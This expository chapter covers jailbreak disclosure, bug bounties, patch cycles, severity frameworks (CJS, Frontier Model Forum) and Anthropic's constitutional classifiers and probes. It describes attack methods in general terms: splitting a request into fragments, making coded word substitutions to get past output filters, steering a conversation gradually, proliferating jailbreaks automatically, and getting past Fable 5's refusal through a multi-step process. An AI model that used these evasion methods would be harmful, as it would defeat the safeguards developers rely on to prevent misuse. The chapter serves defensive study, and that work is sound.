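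Private reporting gives the developer time to make a fix, provided that someone reads the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In 2023 Shen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations and had heard back from one by the time they submitted their paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may prefer not to acknowledge reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence. This is a guess, and developers could also fail to reply because their safety teams are understaffed.

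The remaining option is to withhold the jailbreak. In July 2026 Pliny announced that he had a universal technique but was not releasing it, so outsiders could not test his claim. Withholding a jailbreak protects the public from people who would have copied it, but others can still discover the same weakness independently, and the developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The Discord users who asked others to keep prompts private were also withholding them, but to stop developers from noticing.

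### What the bounties pay for

A *bounty* is a reward that a company pays to outsiders for reporting a weakness. The largest rewards for jailbreaks concern biological weapons, and they come with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder to talk about the work. The programmes differ a good deal, as these three from 2026 show:

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
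|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 per new universal jailbreak | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | No, the NDA covers all findings |
| Anthropic, hacking help from Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model protected by its current classifiers. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, using a private scoring guide, and it alone decides what qualifies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its questions with a single prompt, starting from a new chat and without setting off the moderation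 system. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward and extended the programme to GPT-5.6.

Outside such programmes, jailbreaks often don't qualify for a reward. OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety problems, but ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that it excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language. It does cover prompt injections that take over a user's agent, and Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that the attack must work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but a prompt injection that works one time in ten could still do a lot of damage if an attacker sends it to thousands of people.

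Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google instead directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. When the pair tried these buttons, they could complain about a particular answer but found nowhere to describe how a jailbreak worked.

### Proposals to reform disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to NDAs that never expire. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but under the biology programmes it is unclear whether a researcher who reports it to one company may warn the others. The two also object to companies grading reports about their own products, since a company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Both have a stake in this, because Barton-Cooper has had trouble getting his findings heard and Gleave runs FAR.AI,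 which tests models for developers. Still, the biology programmes' published rules support both complaints.

Under one proposal, NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected companies. Developers would publish their grading criteria, let researchers appeal to an independent expert, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already has an agreement for such sharing. Under the proposal, the Forum would publish how much its members use that agreement.

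In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would assess it, notify every affected company at the same time and agree a date for disclosure. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

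The comparison with software depends on how completely a developer can fix a jailbreak. A software company can often close a hole for good, after which publishing the details does little harm. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so it considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. People easily revived the 2023 prompts by changing a few words, which supports Google's view of the difficulty, though safeguards have improved greatly since then. But developers still need reports when fixes are slow, because they can't begin work on a jailbreak they haven't heard about. Slow fixes are a reason to keep full prompts confidential after the first patch, as the proposal would.

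Developers have moved towards one of the proposals, a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum has released a first version, which Kumari describes as covering cybersecurity safeguards. The largest bounties are for biology.

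## Responding to a reported bypass

A developer who receives a report of a bypass has to find out whether it works, decide how much it matters, and change a safeguard without making the product worse for other users. Developers can write some patches quickly, even from a single example. Hearing about a bypass early is harder, and agreeing on which ones are serious is harder still, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

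### The patch cycle

Suppose a tester tells the caterer that her recipe assistant gives out peanut recipes when someone asks for a story about a baker. A careful response has seven steps:

1. Notice the bypass. Here the tester has reported it, but the caterer might also have found it on a forum or in her own logs.
2. Reproduce it. She sends the prompt several times, since the model's answers vary, and tries it with other forbidden recipes to see how much it unlocks.
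3. Rate it. She decides how much harm it could do and therefore how urgently to act.
4. Patch it. She changes whichever safeguard she controls.
5. Check for new false positives. She runs the patched filter on stored harmless requests and counts how many more it blocks than before.
6. Deploy the patch to all users.
7. Watch for variants. If the baker becomes a pastry chef, or the story becomes a poem, the patch may miss it and the cycle starts again.

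How long the fourth step takes depends on the safeguard. A blocklist entry can take effect within minutes, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a deployed model's own safety training is therefore often months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas a developer can retrain a separate classifier much more often.

A developer in a hurry may be tempted to skip the fifth step. Suppose the caterer's filter blocked 50 of 10,000 harmless requests before the patch and 80 after it. If her cooks send 100,000 harmless requests a month, the patch blocks another 300 of them every month it stays in place. To judge whether that is acceptable, she needs to know how serious the bypass is. The extra blocks may be justified if they stop a jailbreak that dozens of cooks are using, but not if they stop a prompt that only the tester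 has tried.

### Why patches lag behind attacks

Slower patching leaves more bypasses open at once. In a simple model, people discover new bypasses at rate r, and each works for an average time T before a patch stops it, so rT bypasses are open on average. For example, if people discover two a month and each works for ten days, 20 discoveries over 300 days add up to 200 days of open bypasses, an average of 200/300, or about 0.67, open at once.

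If bypasses are discovered independently and at random, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none is open is e^(−rT). In this example that chance is 51%, so an attacker who knew every discovered bypass would have a working one almost half the time.

| Discoveries per month | Days each stays open | Average number open | Share of time with none open |
|---|---|---|---|
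| 2 | 10 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 6 | 10 | 2.00 | 14% |

The average holds over the long run regardless of how the discoveries are spread over time, but the last column needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that people find bypasses independently of one another and at a steady rate. It also assumes that the developer can work on several at once, so that a month with many discoveries doesn't lengthen the delay, and that each patch closes its bypass for good without opening another.

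Real discoveries probably won't fit these assumptions. They may come in clusters after the release of a new model, for instance. If the two bypasses each month always appeared together, the average would still be 0.67, but the system would be clear about 72% of the time and usually have two open for the rest. If half of all patched bypasses, including earlier variants, come back in a new form that works, the developer faces four a month instead of two, and the average number open doubles to 1.33.

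T starts when somebody discovers the bypass, which is usually before the developer knows about it. Suppose only attackers know about the bypass for the first eight of the ten days, and the developer spends the other two working on a patch. Patching instantly would cut T to eight days and raise the clear share from 51% to 59%. Halving the time before the developer notices would cut T to six days and raise the share to 67%. That time can also be far longer than eight days. The "Anarchy" jailbreaks, for example, spent 142 days on Discord before they reached Reddit, so a developer who watched only Reddit would have been exposed for all that time, however fast the patch.

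The model counts all bypasses equally, although one that yields a single biscuit recipe matters much less than one that unlocks every forbidden recipe. It also leaves out how many people know about a bypass. It is mainly useful for showing developers where they are losing time.

### Patching from a single example

A developer who has seen a jailbreak only once has very little to train a classifier on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write more examples, a method they called *jailbreak proliferation*. The model reads the observed jailbreak, summarises how it works and then uses the same style to request other forbidden things. Given the baker story about peanuts, it might write baker stories about sesame or shellfish. The researchers generated 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy.

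They tried this on six strategies that were well known at the time. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting a refused request until it works. Three others hide the request inside a task such as completing a table, persuade the model to add a warning instead of refusing, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. The fifth leads a conversation gradually towards the forbidden subject, and the sixth writes the request in code. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared a variant that was new to the defences. For instance, they switched the coded requests to a different code and disguised the messages in the gradual conversations.

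The researchers compared five ways of using the examples to protect three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Method | How it works | Performance on new variants |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains an existing input classifier further on the examples | Best of the five |
| Regular expressions | A language model writes patterns that match the examples | Much worse than on the original strategies |
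| Embeddings | A small classifier learns from the numbers a text encoder gives each prompt | Also clearly worse |
| Examples in the prompt | The input classifier sees the five most similar examples beside each new prompt | Holds up better than patterns or embeddings |
| Added instructions | A language model writes text to append to the user's prompt that neutralises the attack | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

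Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. If half of all attacks had succeeded before, about one in 500 would then have succeeded with the same strategies and about one in 30 with the variants. Regular expressions also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, as one would expect of a filter that matches wording.

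All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, which Peng and colleagues measured using a collection of real messages sent to ChatGPT. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier. Part of its advantage may have come from learning what ordinary messages look like, since the original classifier had probably never trained on that collection. A developer with real traffic to train on could get the same benefit. The number of generated examples mattered a lot for the retrained classifier, and using a more capable model to write them made a modest difference.

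These results are from November 2024, and the models are now old. The researchers prepared the variants in advance, so the test included no adaptive attacks, and a determined attacker would probably do better than the 15-fold figure suggests. The researchers also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak by examining answers after the model has sent them. Proliferation shortens the two days of patching in the earlier example and may stop some variants before anyone finds them, but it can't begin until someone has noticed the first attack, which may be too late if a single answer could do serious harm.

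### Keeping up as jailbreaks change

A classifier can get worse without anyone changing it, because people stop using the jailbreaks it learned from and switch to others. To measure this, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the timing information came from archived copies of a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. The researchers sampled prompts for each day in proportion to their votes, so that a popular jailbreak appeared often at first and less often as users moved on.

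A classifier trained on the first month of data and not retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Having people label new prompts every week for retraining takes a lot of work, so the researchers used *self-training*. They had the classifier label the new prompts, added those labels to its training data as if they were correct, and retrained it. This works when jailbreaks change gradually. A classifier trained on the baker story can recognise a slightly altered version, and after training on that version it can recognise one altered a little further. Weekly self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false positives at 0.1% of harmless requests. Nobody labelled any prompts after the first month, yet the classifier did as well as one retrained each week with human labels for every earlier prompt.

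Self-training fails when a jailbreak is entirely new. The classifier labels it harmless, and it enters the training data as an example of a harmless prompt. For such cases the researchers built a second system, *active monitoring*, which tests what a prompt does instead of what it looks like. It works as follows:

1. Separate the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, such as the baker story from the question about peanuts.
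2. Put other requests that are known to be harmful into the same wording.
3. Send each combination to a language model.
4. Check whether the answers are harmful. If the wording unlocks several unrelated requests, it is probably a jailbreak.

This method needs no labelled examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, while the self-trained classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. It did worse overall but caught some computer-generated attacks that the self-trained classifier had missed. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new jailbreaks for human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to retrain a classifier automatically (a 1% rate means 10,000 per million harmless prompts).

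Active monitoring can shorten the time before the developer notices a bypass, which faster patching can't do, but it works only after the model has answered.

The experiment covered reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by hand. It also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or weren't trying to get around it. These conditions reasonably described much of the traffic in 2023. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for wording it accepts, and self-training would then reinforce the classifier's mistake.

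### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one reported bypass led to the withdrawal of a commercial model from all its users. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

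On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government described the source of the jailbreak as a "highly credible trusted partner". The government issued its order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days of its release, so could foreign adversaries. That worry had some basis, since CNAS notes that,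 by Anthropic's own account, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Anthropic disagreed with the order the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases if applied to every company.

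Anthropic later made this comparison more thoroughly. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

Many security experts sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who helped to pioneer bug bounties, read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. By her account, the researchers had asked the models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 at first refused, and the researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts that test whether a patch works. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that this was not a bypass. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that more than a hundred experts called on the government to withdraw the order. It also reports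 that Moussouris said she was the only outside expert to have read the research, so the others were presumably relying on second-hand accounts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export limits on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but told CyberScoop that such decisions needed clear rules. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part.

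Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because testing code with known flaws can't establish whether the same prompts would have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss. Moussouris's claim that there was no bypass is harder to accept, since the model refused and the researchers got past the refusal. Anthropic itself calls the finding a borderline bypass. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless work, and the technique reached only that kind of work.

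Even so, the company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. It stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants of the technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

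The patch also made the filter block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports. Users whose requests are blocked see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the patch was worth it. If Moussouris is right about the report, many of the people the patch inconveniences are defenders doing legitimate work.

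The government let selected American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. The patch was only part of the settlement. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments.

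Switching off a model is the fastest way to close a bypass. This bypass was usable for at most about three days after the release, a very short T. But every user lost the model for more than two weeks, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass was serious enough to justify that.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Security teams have a common scale for ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no such scale in June 2026, and three proposals for one appeared within five months.

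The first came from CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would then rate each jailbreak on four scales:

- how many kinds of request it unlocks
- whether it works in a single message, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent
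- how dangerous the resulting content is, compared with what people can already get
- how many people can obtain or reproduce it

The government would match its response to the rating. For a less serious problem it might seek a patch, and for a more serious one it might restrict the model to users with verified identities or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the jailbreak had already spread.

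Anthropic published a draft of its own scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill at prompting someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
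- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The rater adds the four scores to get a level, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale multiplies the factors they represent, as adding logarithms does. This makes sense because a jailbreak that helps attackers twice as much, and that twice as many people can obtain, is roughly four times as dangerous.

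If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been rated high, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it, but the rating would be zero today because every scanner already detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two more of the draft's examples. A public prompt that switches off safe behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and help with a database attack taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

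A rater can raise the total but not lower it. Raising it is useful for a jailbreak that is narrow, unreliable and secret, which would score low on three of the four axes even if it had exposed a critical, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic's other reasons for a higher rating are that the developer can't fix the problem soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

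In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it had contributed to the framework. The Forum uses almost the same four measures as Anthropic's draft and scores each from zero to three. It groups them into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use).

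| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Frontier Model Forum (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 to 4; 4 means expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 0 to 3; 3 means attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 if it works for one action or target; 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
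| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | 0 if an expert has to steer the model; 3 if a novice can automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public | 0 if it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
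| Final rating | The sum gives CJS-0 to CJS-4, which raters can raise but not lower | Severity and likelihood add up to a rating from low to critical |

The two systems differ most in how they define the top score for capability gain. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model's output with the work of human experts, whereas the Forum compares it with what a model could do without safeguards. This measure outweighs the others in both systems. Under the Forum's framework, for example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if criminals already sell an equally good service. The Forum adds that such a jailbreak can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

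Either system would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5 without settling it. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon technique had a capability gain of zero and would rate at the bottom whatever its other scores. An official who disagreed would have to show that the technique gave attackers something new. Anthropic proposed a rule that, by its own tests, would give its own recent incident the lowest rating, which is a reason to want someone else to do the scoring. If developers assign the scores, a shared scale does little to address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers dispute the severity of outside researchers' findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act.

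Another weakness of the zero-gain rule is that it measures how much a jailbreak adds to what is already available, so the baseline rises with each new ability that attackers get from any public model. If one company's model begins to give out a dangerous kind of help, similar jailbreaks of every other model score zero for capability gain, and no company has a high-rated problem to fix, even though attackers can do more than before. The rule still helps a developer decide which report to deal with first, which Kumari describes as one of the framework's purposes.

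Ratings can also go out of date within days. A secret technique scores low for discovery until someone posts it, and then it scores high even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who postpones a patch because of a low score has to check the score again. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to begin temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the rating, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

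The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on its framework before then. Both scales cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends judging an actual incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained access to data or set off an automated action, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. A company that connects a model to its own systems needs to assess those consequences as well as rate the jailbreak.

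## Training classifiers to catch attacks they have not seen

A blocklist can match only what someone has written on it, whereas a classifier learns from examples. Its developer labels many texts as allowed or forbidden, trains a model to give the forbidden ones higher scores, and chooses a threshold above which the filter blocks a text. The model learns the boundary from the examples, but it can also score texts that weren't among them. If the caterer trains a classifier on peanut requests in ten languages and on riddles about satay sauce, it may also catch a new riddle about the spread that Americans eat with jelly. But it may also miss that riddle or block a question about jam, and she can't unblock the question by deleting an entry, as she could with a blocklist.

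How far a classifier generalises depends largely on its training examples. Real jailbreaks cover only what people have already tried. Anthropic instead had language models write most of the examples from a set of rules.

### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a *constitution*, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to forbid and allow. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from flagging all chemistry. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the constitution and generate new training examples.

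A model without refusal training generates the examples by writing requests under each heading and then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiply these by translating, paraphrasing, wrapping them in known jailbreaks and combining these changes. In the caterer's case, one request for peanut biscuits would become a request in Portuguese, a story about a baker, and a story about a baker in Portuguese. All keep the label "forbidden", which should train the classifier to rely on the peanuts rather than the wording. The researchers also have a model generate new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks, and some of these attacks are spread over several messages. They add ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives.

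They use this material to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's message. Its training includes attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer might get past a check on the output. The output classifier scores the text so far after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. This lets users see text as the model produces it instead of waiting for a check at the end.

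The researchers set the two thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, on multi-message conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, the guarded system's refusal rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than the unguarded model's.

### The first version under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the attacks, based on usage logs, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions.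 Nine contained answers to more than six, but many of the best reports exploited the grading, for instance by getting very long answers that gained points through their length.

One reported attack that initially looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Developers should therefore test the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.

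The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have used it. The researchers then built a practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it only with automated attacks, including disguises that the training examples had not covered. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise in that data all improved the results.

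In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 combined hours. Nobody had passed every level with a single technique at that point, but Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that the challenge produced one universal jailbreak.

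### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that beat the original design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals the names of food flavourings. Suppose a cook tells the recipe assistant to write "raisins" whenever it means peanuts. An output filter receives only a recipe for raisin biscuits, and cannot detect the substitution without the cook's message.

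These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The proposed remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. It can catch the raisins, and it has a better chance against a user who leads the conversation towards a forbidden subject in small steps. Checking single messages takes less compute but may miss such an attack, because each step may look harmless when read alone. An exchange classifier still covers only one conversation. If the cook asks for the dry ingredients in one conversation and the wet ones in another, only account monitoring can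 connect the two.

### Making the check cheap enough for all traffic

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. The researchers reduced this with a *cascade*, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges fairly often, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. It passed on about 10% of traffic. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, but its first stage checks whether the topic is biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for harmful exchanges and jailbreaks.

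The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, which uses numbers that the main model computes anyway as it handles each token. If a is the row of those numbers (the model's activations), the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

p = σ(w·a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

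Training a probe to work during an answer is harder than the formula suggests, because each example has one label for the whole conversation. If two conversations begin identically but only one turns out harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not stop an answer. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

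A probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores whenever the probe flags an exchange, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. A developer can move a separate classifier from one model to another, but has to train a probe on the model it will protect. The caterer rents her model, so she can't build a probe.

The researchers paid outsiders to attack each design and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

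| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

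The final system is clearly cheaper to run than the first design, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a large model by Anthropic's estimate. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They spent about 1,700 hours in total, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

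Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of that drop didn't come from the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

About 98% of the recipe assistant's blocks were mistakes when one request in 10,000 was an attack. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct.

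In general, if a share h of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the others, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

When h is tiny, a better catch rate barely changes the result. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful requests would still be wrong 99% of the time it blocked something. Reducing f makes much more difference, as the refusal rates of Anthropic's systems show when applied to the same invented traffic, assuming that each would catch 95 of the 100:

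| Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the 2025 prototype) | 4,400,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.38% (the practical version of 2025) | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% (the example above) | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.05% (the final 2026 system) | 5,000 | 1.9% |

For half of all blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

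Such a classifier can still be worth using. In the example, it blocks about 105 innocent requests for each harmful one it stops, which is acceptable if the harmful request concerns a pathogen but not if it's for a rude poem. The developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent, though a pattern of blocks on one account is better evidence. If the service in the example closed the account behind every blocked request, nearly all the people it banned would be innocent.

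### The safety margin

A developer may prefer to block requests that are probably harmless but very close to the boundary. Anthropic calls this band of requests the *safety margin*. If the caterer blocked recipes containing any nut, her filter would have a margin around peanuts. It could still block a peanut recipe that scored a little too low. A cook who fooled the filter slightly might get a recipe for almond biscuits, but would need a stronger trick to get one with peanuts.

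For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. The first is prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. The second is "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits. Anthropic aims to block this too, because professional testers and criminals both do it and the classifier can't distinguish between them. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes scanning public systems and looking for flaws that other models can already find. The fourth is benign work such as debugging. The margin covers a large part of the low-risk group and some of the benign one.

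Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The underlying model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company wanted to release its other abilities without waiting for a more precise classifier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The burden fell unevenly, however, because they diverted almost every question about biology to a weaker model.

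The company has since narrowed the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's tests, although work in fields such as virology and toxicology still goes there. With Fable 5.1 in September, interventions over hacking fell by about 60% per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents this as a fall in false positives, but part of it came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate.

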